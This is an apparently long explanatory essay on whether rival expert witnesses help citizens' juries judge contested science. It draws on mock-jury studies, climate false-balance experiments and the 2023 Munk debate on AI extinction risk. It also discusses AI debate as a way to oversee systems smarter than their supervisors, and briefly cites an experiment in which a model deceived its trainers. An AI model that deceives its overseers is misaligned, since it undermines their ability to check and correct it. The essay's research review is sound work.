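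Both sides also have to know the facts and have time to present them. If the toxicologist has missed one of the three studies, the council never hears about that study. In the Scottish juries, one side supplied much more information than the other, even though both had equal speaking time.

The theory also assumes that the listener understands what the speakers reveal. The council can easily count ten studies, but if two of the seven reassuring ones followed the babies for only a week, it needs to know why that matters.

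The most important condition is that the listener can check the statements. The council can look up whether a study found kidney damage, but not whether the dentist is right to put the chance of serious harm at one in a thousand, because that figure is her judgement. The toxicologist can offer a higher figure, but he has no hidden document that would prove hers wrong. Most of what experts say about AI extinction is also judgement that listeners can't look up.

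### When the listener cannot check

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies experts who know the truth, want to sway the decision in their own direction, and can say anything. A listener who hears only one such expert misses much of what the expert knows.

For example, suppose the council must choose a dose between 0 and 100 units. Only the dentist knows the best dose, which is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and she always wants the council to go 10 units above it. If the council believed her figures, she would report 10 units too many. If it learned to subtract 10, she would add 20, so the council can't rely on exact figures from her. The most she can credibly tell it is whether the best dose is below or above 30, after which the council picks the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If the best dose is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and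 65. She therefore prefers 15 when the best dose is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so she has no reason to lie about which side it falls on.

Krishna and Morgan then add a second expert, who speaks after the first. Hearing both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but the second adds nothing useful if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposing experts, a single round of statements never reveals everything they know. With a further round of rebuttal, the listener may learn the whole truth. This is a decent theoretical argument for letting rival witnesses reply to each other. The Scottish organisers had to remind their witnesses that they were free to do so.

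However, the council in this model has to know which way each expert leans and how far, and then work out what each would say if the truth were different. A panel of residents will not do that. The experts in the model also know the truth perfectly. If the dentist and the toxicologist each had only a rough idea of the best dose, the council could no longer tell a slanted report from an honest mistake.

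A more serious limitation here is that both theories attribute disagreement to motive. They assume the two experts would give the same answer if neither had a stake in it. This fits some courtroom witnesses fairly well, but it poorly describes two AI researchers who have read the same papers and sincerely estimate the probability of extinction at 1% and 50%. Neither researcher knows the true probability, so neither is hiding it from the audience. Opposition might still help an audience see why they differ, but theorems about concealment don't guarantee that it will.

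### Mock jurors and bad science

In 1993 the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science away from juries. The justices expected cross-examination and opposing witnesses to limit the damage from any that got through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing that expectation, and she reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

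She and Lora Levett published the best-known test of opposing experts in 2008. Their mock jurors read the transcript of an invented criminal trial in which a defence expert relied on research that was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no reply. Others read a reply from an ordinary prosecution expert, or from one who specifically addressed the methods behind the defence expert's testimony. If opposition works as the justices hoped, the reply should hurt the defence much more when the research is flawed than when it is sound.

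Jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony returned more guilty verdicts whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. They had become more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling good testimony from bad. This is awkward for anyone running a citizens' hearing, because a panel that has become indiscriminately sceptical can look very much like one that is thinking critically.

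Kovera's explanation is that the second expert made jurors doubt whether scientists generally accepted the research, so they doubted both witnesses. People naturally infer this when they see two experts disagree, but it is a bad inference when lawyers pick the experts. Something similar can happen when broadcasters pair a climate scientist with a sceptic.

In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) ran three more experiments with different material, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial, and again found general scepticism. She also tested versions of the opposing expert designed to counter the influence of jurors' attitudes and of the way experts present their credentials. She thought these might have potential but needed more work. Jones and Kovera later succeeded with an opposing expert who used a visual demonstration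 to take jurors through the flaws in the other side's study and show how each one undermined its conclusion. This may have worked because it helped jurors see why the flaws mattered.

Results for cross-examination are similarly mixed in Kovera's review. Scientifically informed questions helped mock jurors notice that a study had no control group. They didn't help when a study measured something other than what it was supposed to, or when a psychological test gave unreliable scores.

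Lawyers may not ask the informed questions anyway. Kovera and two colleagues showed attorneys the testimony that an opposing expert planned to give, and varied the quality of her research. Of the attorneys, 95% said they would try to keep the testimony out of the trial, however good the research was, and they criticised the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Judges were no better at deciding what to admit. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises a later study by Chorn and Kovera, which found that judges, attorneys and jurors were all largely insensitive to scientific quality. Jurors aren't alone in this weakness, which strengthens the case for letting rival experts, who know what to look for, question each other.

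### Attacking the research or attacking the expert

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, came closer to a real hearing because their jurors heard two experts and then discussed the case. They put 192 students into 32 juries of six and played them a recorded trial about a man who blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at work. One expert described a study in which the chemicals caused cancer in rats, and the other described a study in which they did not.

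One of the two studies was much better. Only that study had a control group, gave the rats realistic doses and had passed peer review. The researchers swapped which side had the better study, so that jurors who decided only out of sympathy for the patient would be right half the time. They counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the better study.

Every jury heard a lawyer question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard the lawyer go through the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after a discussion of up to half an hour.

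| Average credibility rating | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exposed: expert with the better study | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Flaws exposed: expert with the weaker study | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Credentials only: expert with the better study | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Credentials only: expert with the weaker study | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Before deliberating, the jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost the same. Afterwards, their ratings of the two differed by about a point and a half, compared with less than half a point in the other juries. The better expert's rating went up, so these jurors had not simply turned against experts. The discussion seems to have spread an understanding of the flaws that only some jurors had at first.

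The results for verdicts are less clear. Salerno and colleagues combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a 22-point score. In their statistical model, discussion helped everyone who had heard about the flaws. Among jurors who hadn't, it slightly hurt those who don't much enjoy thinking hard, though that decline was only marginally significant. But in the simple averages, scores rose by about 1.2 points after discussion whether or not jurors had heard about the flaws. So the claim that discussion helps only after questions about the research depends on the model, and the credibility ratings support it better than the verdicts do.

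Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About a fifth ran out of time, which implies that roughly a dozen unanimously sided with the weaker study.

Of the jurors' comments about the experts, 80% concerned the research and only 14% concerned matters such as credentials or pay. Yet the juries that talked proportionally more about credentials and pay were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who already favoured the better study won over the others by adding arguments that were easier to grasp. With only 32 juries, the result is borderline. Even if the result holds, it is not very reassuring, because the two experts had similar credentials and fees. Jurors could not use these arguments to tell which study was better, and a persuasive juror who favoured the worse study could have used them too.

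The participants were also students with an average age of 19, and the researchers selected those who scored high or low on enjoying mental effort. A citizens' panel would have more varied members and more time. It could also ask its own questions, which none of these mock jurors could do.

### Taking the expert out

The British innovation foundation Nesta tested whether those questions matter by running 36 workshops in which 280 people, broadly reflective of the UK, discussed AI in public services. Half the workshops, chosen at random, included a question session with an independent AI expert. Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* reports that participants rated the quality of the discussion at 4.76 out of 5, with no meaningful difference between the two kinds of workshop. Their attitudes to AI became more favourable by about 0.39 points on a five-point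 scale, with or without the expert. People enjoyed the sessions with an expert slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The most likely reason is that the expert had little to add. All the participants watched nine short animated videos that Nesta had made with experts. Nesta had independent people check the videos for accuracy and balance. It had also researched what people would want to ask, and the videos answered many of those questions. An organiser with a small budget could reasonably conclude that good prepared material can replace a live expert on a subject like this.

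The experiment provides much less evidence about opposing experts, because it had only one expert. Nesta suggests that live questions might be more useful where experts disagree. The experiment also didn't measure whether participants ended up better informed or reasoned better. Its measures were mostly participants' own ratings of the experience, and even a rating of 4.76 out of 5 wouldn't show that they had understood what they heard. The ratings were also so close to the top of the scale that the expert had little room to raise them.

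### Two AI debaters or one adviser

AI researchers want to know whether opposition helps because future systems may know more than the people supervising them, who may then be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges, hoping that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Experimenters usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer and takes questions. These experiments can inform the use of human witnesses because researchers can give both debaters the same ability, which organisers cannot do with, for example, a professor and a trade-body spokesman.

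Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge 121 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Fact-checkers had already settled each claim using scientific papers. Participants gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, and answered again. They could question the AI systems, which had sources to cite.

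The share of correct answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser. The difference was largest for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by about seven percentage points after debates and fell by about seven after sessions with an adviser. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of adviser sessions and 9% of debates. Sceptics became more accurate after both, and for them the advantage of debate was too small to rule out chance.

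Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the adviser. Even with debate, they did only slightly better than someone who answered "50%" every time, who would have scored 0.25.

The single adviser did so badly largely because the researchers assigned it the wrong side about half the time. This made sense for studying what happens when an AI system can't be trusted, but a citizens' jury would not normally choose its adviser at random between someone who is right and someone who is wrong.

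Participants were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, an adviser who was right in 70% of cases would have brought participants to about 70% accuracy, the same as the debate, and a more reliable adviser would have done better. This calculation is rough because it assumes that people would treat a reliable adviser as they treated this one. Still, it suggests that opposing experts mainly protect listeners against a bad informant, and that listeners with a good informant may judge less accurately if they hear a debate instead.

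Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics, such as whether there had ever been a real market for supersonic passenger aircraft. Their five experiments had 507 human participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant saw only one debate or adviser, so nobody could improve with practice. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

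Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With an adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, though people became more confident. The rise after the debate is statistically significant, but it slightly overstates the debate's benefit because that group happened to start lower. The final scores were only about nine points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance with roughly a hundred people in each group. The question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

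In one condition of Carro and colleagues' study, groups of two to four people discussed the debate with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Combining individual answers by vote did better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Carro and colleagues calculated these figures from answers people had given separately, so no group actually voted. The discussions were also short, whereas Salerno's juries had half an hour, and discussion helped them tell the experts apart once they knew about the flaws. Organisers could easily check whether discussion helps by collecting each juror's private answer before it starts.

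Older experiments summarised by Carro and colleagues gave mixed results that fit the theory rather well. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a long story when they couldn't see all of the relevant text. Debates did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Rahman and colleagues note that non-experts reached 88% accuracy in one such experiment. A debater with the text can show the judge a passage that the other debater left out, much as the toxicologist produces his three studies. When the debaters had no such extra information, AI judges did not consistently do better after a debate than when they answered on their own.

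### What a known right answer does to the comparison

Choosing questions with known answers changes what researchers are testing. If a claim about masks has already been settled, one debater can cite the evidence that settled it. When debate helps, it presumably does so partly because listeners hear this evidence. Neither side has such evidence on AI extinction.

In experiments where the answer is known, one debater also argues for a wrong answer. Listeners have to pick a winner, and researchers can count how often they pick correctly. But two experts who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 50% may both be wrong, and a listener who settles on 10% has not necessarily done worse than one who sided with either.

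*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper from Carro's group, notes that most debate experiments had relied on questions with established answers. It used subjective questions instead, which may have no correct answer. An experiment on such questions can only measure which debater people found persuasive. Whether AI will kill everyone, by contrast, is a factual question with an answer that nobody knows yet.

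Uncertainty about the answer does strengthen one argument for calling opposing experts. An organiser may not need a second witness on a settled question, because they can find an informant who is right much more than 70% of the time, but nobody can say who that informant would be on AI extinction. If the organiser picks only one expert and that expert is badly wrong, the jury has no protection, and the COVID experiment suggests that it would often follow the expert.

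Some steps in the extinction argument are more like the claim about masks. If one expert cites an experiment in which a model deceived the people training it, the other can point out that the researchers had instructed the model to pursue its goal above all else, and a juror can check that in the published paper. For steps like this, the experiments give some reason to expect that hearing both sides will help jurors, particularly if the second expert shows them why the flaw matters.

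## Climate science: two sides where most experts agree

On climate change, organisers have a much weaker reason to call two opposing experts than when they can't tell which expert to trust. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but recent studies find that the public puts the figure at only 57% to 67%, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017). A hearing with one speaker for each side could easily make the public's estimate less accurate.

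Officials under President Trump have twice tried to organise a challenge to the scientific majority, first as a public debate and later as a written report.

### The red team that never met

Military planners sometimes appoint a red team to attack a plan and a blue team to defend it, to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, who had worked at the US Department of Energy under President Obama, suggested doing the same with climate science, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quickly took up the idea. According to E&E News' *Pruitt aide wanted to fast-track hire of Obama official*, his chief of staff told Koonin in May that Pruitt was "very excited", and the agency planned to hire Koonin to convene the exercise. By June, EcoWatch reports, Pruitt was describing the exercise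 to the board of a coal industry group.

The military model fits this case badly. A commander who orders a red-team exercise normally wants the plan to work and will suffer if it doesn't. Pruitt was repealing climate regulations, and public doubt about the science would have helped him whether or not the red team found a real error. Officers watching a war game also know that the red team exists to attack the plan, so they don't take its size as a measure of how many colleagues oppose it. Television viewers watching two teams of climate scientists might well mistake the size of each team for a measure of how many scientists share its view.

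The people who stopped the exercise had other worries. In July, Trump's top energy adviser complained by email that nobody was clearing the plans with the White House and that they seemed to be "getting out of control", according to The Hill's *White House thought Pruitt’s climate idea was ‘out of control’*. Bogardus (2017) reported that David Schnare, who had served on Trump's EPA transition team, criticised the exercise in an article the same month. The EPA then drafted an announcement. BuzzFeed News' *Here's The EPA Press Release Announcing The "Red Team/Blue Team" Climate Debate* describes how Koonin and another physicist, William Happer, edited it to call for other agencies to co-sponsor the exercise. White House officials saw a draft and blocked it.

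Trump liked the idea, but his chief of staff, John Kelly, stopped it, according to a New York Times story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2018) republished. Kelly and other officials thought it was politically risky and poorly planned, and in mid-December one of Kelly's deputies told a meeting that Kelly considered it "dead", according to FERN. Some of the officials feared that a public argument about science would distract from repealing regulations. Pruitt was still hinting in March 2018 that the plan was alive, according to E&E News' *Pruitt’s climate clash was declared dead. There’s a Plan B*, but no debate followed.

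In these accounts, nobody in the White House objected that two equal teams would misrepresent the balance of opinion among climate scientists. Like the science court in Minnesota, the exercise collapsed before anyone could learn how an audience would respond to it.

### The 2025 report and the lawsuit

In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists, including Koonin, to form a Climate Working Group. Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). The Energy Department published the group's report, which questioned how severe global warming is, on 29 July. The same day, the EPA proposed to repeal its endangerment finding, the official determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. US climate regulation depends on that finding, and the EPA's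 head cited the new report as a reason to repeal it.

The five worked in secret, as a red team without a blue team, so mainstream scientists had no chance to question them before publication. In September 2025 more than 85 climate scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published their own reply, a review of over 400 pages, which concluded that the report was biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy.

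The two groups never wrote a joint statement of the kind that English courts require, so readers would have to compare the two documents themselves to work out which disputes matter. A patient reader could learn a good deal about the groups' disagreements this way, but few citizens will read several hundred pages to do so.

Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how the department had set up the panel, citing a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet openly and include a balance of viewpoints. The department disbanded the panel, apparently hoping to avoid the case, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Judge Rules Department Of Energy’s Climate Working Group Was Illegal*. The government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law, and a judge ordered it to hand over the panel's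 records, as E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports.

On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the panel was an advisory committee and that the law applied to it. The department had not denied that it failed to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints, according to a New York Times article posted by the International District Energy Association (2026). According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young found that releasing the records had made up for the secrecy, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law. He didn't rule on whether the report's science was right.

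Meeting the law's balance requirement wouldn't necessarily have prevented false balance. If Wright had added five mainstream scientists and opened the meetings, the panel might have satisfied the court, but people watching would still have seen experts evenly split.

The 97% figure measures agreement that humans are causing warming, whereas the working group mainly questioned how bad the warming is. A juror who heard one of the five testify and was then told that 97% of climate scientists disagree with him would be misled, because the figure is about a different question. Organisers who want to tell jurors how experts are divided need a survey on the claim that the witnesses dispute.

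### Two comments and a complete count

The organisers could show everyone that survey, so that the jurors know how far the experts agree. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether hearing two opposing speakers can still mislead people who have this information.

Koehler's last experiment used a panel of economists at leading American universities who vote on statements about policy. He recruited 402 Americans online and showed each one statement, with the percentages of the panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Two of the four statements had strong support. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. The other two divided the panel, including one on whether a higher minimum wage would make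 it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and the instructions made clear that Koehler had chosen one from each side.

The people who read the comments saw considerably less agreement among the economists on the two high-consensus statements. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the statements that divided the panel. The effect was modest overall, since this contrast between the two kinds of statement accounted for about 3% of the variation in how much agreement people perceived.

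Koehler measured perceived agreement in three ways. The comments clearly affected people's ratings of how much the economists agreed, and their estimates of the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. The effect on their estimates of how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement was smaller and could have been chance. So a juror may be able to repeat the ratio fairly accurately and still feel that the field is in dispute. Organisers who only ask jurors how many experts in a hundred hold each view could miss this, and should also ask whether there is enough agreement among the experts to act on.

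Seeing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement. The order of the two economists did affect one answer. People thought there was more basis for policy when the economist who agreed came first, with an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale against 2.87. The Scottish organisers were therefore sensible to toss a coin, which kept them from choosing who benefited from the order but didn't remove the benefit.

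Koehler's three earlier experiments used film reviews and about 800 participants. Everyone saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films, and some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. They then estimated each film's overall score out of 100. The excerpts made people slightly worse at telling films that critics agreed were good from films that divided them. The effects were 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.59 in the third, where people had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it. On the 100-point scale these differences are small, around one point or less in the first two experiments and about five in the third.

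In the third experiment, people who had read the opposed excerpts also thought the critics agreed much less in general, by about one standard deviation. However, when Koehler asked whether the reviews of a film often disagreed, some of them may have answered about the ten pairs of reviews they had just read, which he had chosen because they disagreed.

Participants in these experiments didn't meet any experts or have anything at stake, and most of the film participants spent about five minutes on the task. A citizens' jury has days to absorb a survey of experts, but it also spends hours with the witnesses. Koehler suspects that watching two experts debate would distort people's impressions more than reading two sentences did.

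Later experiments have found the same pattern on other subjects. In *Not every story has two sides* (Han, Snook and Day, 2024), 254 people read about a police interrogation tactic. Two opposing arguments lowered the agreement they perceived among experts, especially when the true agreement was high, and made them less willing to have experts testify about the tactic in court. The same team's MUN Psych & Law Lab (2025) reports that three comments from each side lowered perceived agreement on a question where 94% of experts agreed. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (Han, Snook and Day, 2026), 307 people learned that nearly 90% of experts think body language is an unreliable sign of lying. Balanced comments again lowered the agreement they perceived.

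### How well a statement of the evidence works

The usual remedy is to let both sides speak but tell the audience where most experts stand, which journalists call weight-of-evidence reporting. Research on climate change is more encouraging about this approach than the experiments above, which might suggest that it fails.

In *When Fairness is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments in which people encountered claims by climate contrarians, either alone or paired with the mainstream view. The contrarian claims made people think experts agreed less, even when a climate scientist's view accompanied them. This happened whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But people who afterwards read a statement of the broader expert consensus did not lower their estimates of expert agreement, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

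In a similar test, Cook and his co-authors randomly divided 714 Americans into five groups and asked them what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. All but one group read an invented news article that put mainstream and contrarian scientists on an equal footing.

| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| The two-sided article | 63.5% |
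| An explanation of false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| A statement of the 97% agreement, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both messages, then the article | 83.9% |

The article lowered people's estimates by about five points, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is barely significant by the usual statistical test. Adding the statement raised estimates by more than 22 points compared with the article alone. An organiser who can use only one safeguard should choose the statement.

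These results are compatible with Koehler's because the two studies made different comparisons. In Cook's study, the group that read the statement still guessed 86%, although the statement gave the figure as 97%. The article may have lowered their guesses, or they may not have fully believed the statement. The study can't show which, because no group read the statement without the article. Koehler did make that comparison, and found that the opposing comments still distorted people's impressions somewhat even when they had the full count. So a statement of the evidence probably corrects most of the false impression, but not all of it.

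The two-sided article mainly changed what people thought experts believed. It had no statistically significant effect on whether they accepted that humans cause climate change or on which policies they supported. But Dolan (2025), in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, describes research at Cambridge and Oxford in which brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered perceived consensus, which in turn tended to weaken belief in human-caused climate change.

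A statement of the evidence may also lose its effect more easily when a speaker attacks the statement itself. Cook and his co-authors mention an earlier experiment in which people read about the consensus and then about a petition, supposedly signed by 31,000 science graduates, that denied the consensus existed. The two messages cancelled each other out. A witness at a hearing could do the same by telling the jurors that the organisers' survey asked the wrong people. The witness might be right, so someone who knows how the survey was done should be there to answer.

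### Why a speaker outweighs a ratio

Psychologists have known for decades that a vivid individual case tends to influence people more than a statistic does. In an experiment Koehler describes, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew the interviewer had picked him because he was unusually cruel. A juror can likewise know the organisers searched hard for a dissenting scientist and still treat him as representative of the field.

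A person who hears one expert say yes and another say no may also start from an even split and move too little when they see the numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes a related habit of reducing graded evidence to two opposing categories. Watching experts clash may also leave people unsure about everything. Koehler's experiments can't separate these explanations, and more than one may be right.

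If the problem is that people see one speaker against one, an obvious solution is to make the panel match the true ratio of expert opinion. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tried this in three experiments with 887 students in Germany. The students watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease, with either three supporters and three opponents or five supporters and one opponent. In the last experiment, everyone on the panel spoke. The opponents made students less willing to be vaccinated, and outnumbering them did not reliably reduce this effect, even though more than 80% of students in the two larger experiments could say exactly how many supporters or opponents had been there.

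Replying directly to the opponent's claims worked much better than warning about false balance. In those two experiments, replies accounted for about 6% to 15% of the variation in how far students' views shifted, while the warning accounted for at most 4%. Han and colleagues found in 2026 that the warning had little effect, but they measured how much people thought experts agreed, whereas Schmid and colleagues measured views about the vaccine. A warning may help people resist a bad argument without helping them recognize how one-sided expert opinion is.

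For a citizens' hearing, this suggests spending the money on one mainstream scientist who can answer the dissenter well, rather than on adding four more. Presenting the figures on expert agreement more vividly may also help. Koehler cites a study of the false claim that vaccines cause autism, in which such figures protected people's beliefs better when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

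### Why invite the dissenters at all

Most experts in a field have sometimes been wrong. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but two Australian researchers blamed a bacterium and turned out to be right. A hearing on ulcers that excluded them would have missed the most important evidence. But experiments eventually changed doctors' minds, and a lay audience in 1983 could hardly have known which side to believe. People also remember dissenters who were right more than those who were wrong, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often dissenters are right.

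The other argument for inviting dissenters is that leaving them out makes people suspicious. If an audience learns that the organisers turned away a qualified scientist, it may wonder what he would have said. Schmid and colleagues don't want to ban deniers from television either. They think that broadcasters give an unscientific view too much weight, and that they can correct this without silencing anyone.

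Researchers could measure how much suspicion exclusion causes by telling half the groups that the organisers had refused a dissenting witness, then asking everyone how far they trusted the hearing. The experiments by Koehler, Cook and Schmid had no such group, so they establish one drawback of including dissenters without measuring the harm of leaving them out. Including dissenters may not reassure everyone, however. According to *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?*, people with opposite convictions can each believe the half of a balanced account that suits them and dismiss the rest, and so end up further apart.

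More climate research can show whether the majority is right about the climate, but experiments on audiences can't. Adversarial review could still help by finding mistakes, if the challengers name specific claims that later measurements can check. If a red team had listed its objections in 2017, scientists could by now have compared some of them with nearly a decade of data. Such a list would be useful to both sides and wouldn't need a television audience, but unfortunately neither Pruitt nor Wright set up anything like this.

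### How AI extinction differs

Climate scientists have temperature records that go back to the nineteenth century. Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also published regular assessments of the research, after inviting outside experts to criticise the drafts. An organiser can therefore explain where the 97% comes from and why it deserves weight, even though the majority could be wrong.

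There is no such record for AI extinction, and AI experts have no clear majority view on how likely it is. Even a majority view would deserve less deference than the one on climate, because it would rest mostly on judgement. Dissenters on AI are therefore more likely to be right than dissenters on climate, and leaving them out would do more harm.

False balance is in one respect less of a danger with AI extinction risk than with climate science. In Koehler's study, opposing comments did little harm when the economists really were divided, so two witnesses who disagree about AI extinction may give jurors a roughly correct impression that experts disagree. But Koehler's participants only had to judge how many people said yes or no. Experts on AI extinction give probabilities, so the organisers would need to show jurors the whole spread of estimates and how many experts decline to give one.

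## The Munk Debate and the Harvard event on AI extinction

At two public events, live audiences heard the case for AI extinction risk and were polled before and after. In Toronto in June 2023, two scientists argued for it and two against, and support fell slightly. At Harvard in March 2026, an author made the case to a moderator who raised objections, and the audience became more worried. These polls can't show that the case persuades people until an opponent answers it.

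### Four scientists in Toronto

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which prominent speakers argue over a motion and the audience votes twice. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the series held a sold-out debate on 22 June 2023 on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, so each side had a leading expert.

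Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that each debater had six minutes to open and a brief rebuttal. All four then argued freely for about 40 minutes before making closing statements. The debate used paired advocates, but it included much more direct exchange than the Scottish juries heard.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first saw a result of 61% to 39%. A comment under his article copies the organisers' later tally of 64% to 36%, which gave the opponents a gain of 4%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also gave 4%, but the results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now lists a swing of 3%.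 Rounding probably explains the difference. For example, a fall in support from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly four points, but becomes three if both figures are rounded first.

Either way, the opponents won, because the series awards victory to the side that gains support. Their win was small compared with the swings at the other Munk Debates, which have ranged from 0 to 28 points, with a median of 6.

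### What a swing of three points can mean

Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, pointed out in an online discussion that the side with fewer supporters has an advantage under this scoring. It has more people to convert. Suppose a fraction p of the audience supports the motion, and a fraction x of each side switches. The motion loses px of the audience and gains (1 − p)x, so support becomes

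p − px + (1 − p)x = p − x(2p − 1).

The term 2p − 1 is the majority's lead. In Toronto the lead was 34 points, so if a tenth of each side had switched, support would have fallen by 3.4 points, to 63.6%. Support that started at 90% would have fallen to 82%. When the same share of each side switches, any majority shrinks towards half, unless the audience was evenly split to begin with, in which case support does not change.

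The organisers' figures fit this well. Support would fall by three or four points if about 9% to 12% of each side switched, in which case neither team was more persuasive than the other. But the figures also fit many other patterns of switching. If 67 of 100 voters start for the motion and 33 against, support falls to 64% whether three supporters switch and nobody else does, or 13 supporters and 10 opponents switch. In the second case, Bengio and Tegmark would have converted 30% of the people who disagreed with them, and LeCun and Mitchell only 19%, yet LeCun and Mitchell would still have won.

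Such a result is easy to misread. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three percentage points was the net change, so at least 3% switched and possibly more. The organisers could have found the actual share by linking each person's two votes, but it can't be calculated from the totals.

The email vote is another problem, because nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. If nobody had changed their mind, but 60% of the motion's opponents and 53% of its supporters had replied, the result would have been 64% to 36%. People who felt their side had done well may have been slightly more likely to vote, and that would be enough to produce the whole swing.

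Von Wendt, who says he believes the risk is serious, thought the real shift might have been larger than reported. He counted the raised hands in the video among people seated behind the stage and found almost a tie. His sample was a few people in one part of a large hall, and he had no count of the same people from before the debate.

### What the audience was voting on

The ballot also left unclear what a yes vote meant. In an interview recorded before the debate and published by The Hub, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, defined an existential risk as the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it could never recover. Mitchell, in her own interview, described it as something that would essentially kill off all of humanity. Tegmark's third route to disaster, after rogue AI and malicious use, was companies, armies and governments handing over their decisions to AI because those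 that refuse get outcompeted. People could permanently lose control that way and still be alive, which might count as an existential risk under Griffiths's definition but wouldn't under Mitchell's.

The motion also set no threshold for how likely a threat has to be. By von Wendt's account, Tegmark put the probability above 10%, LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping people out, and Mitchell considered it negligible. A listener who left believing the probability was 2% could reasonably have voted either way. Someone whose estimate fell from 60% to 15%, a large change, would probably still have voted yes.

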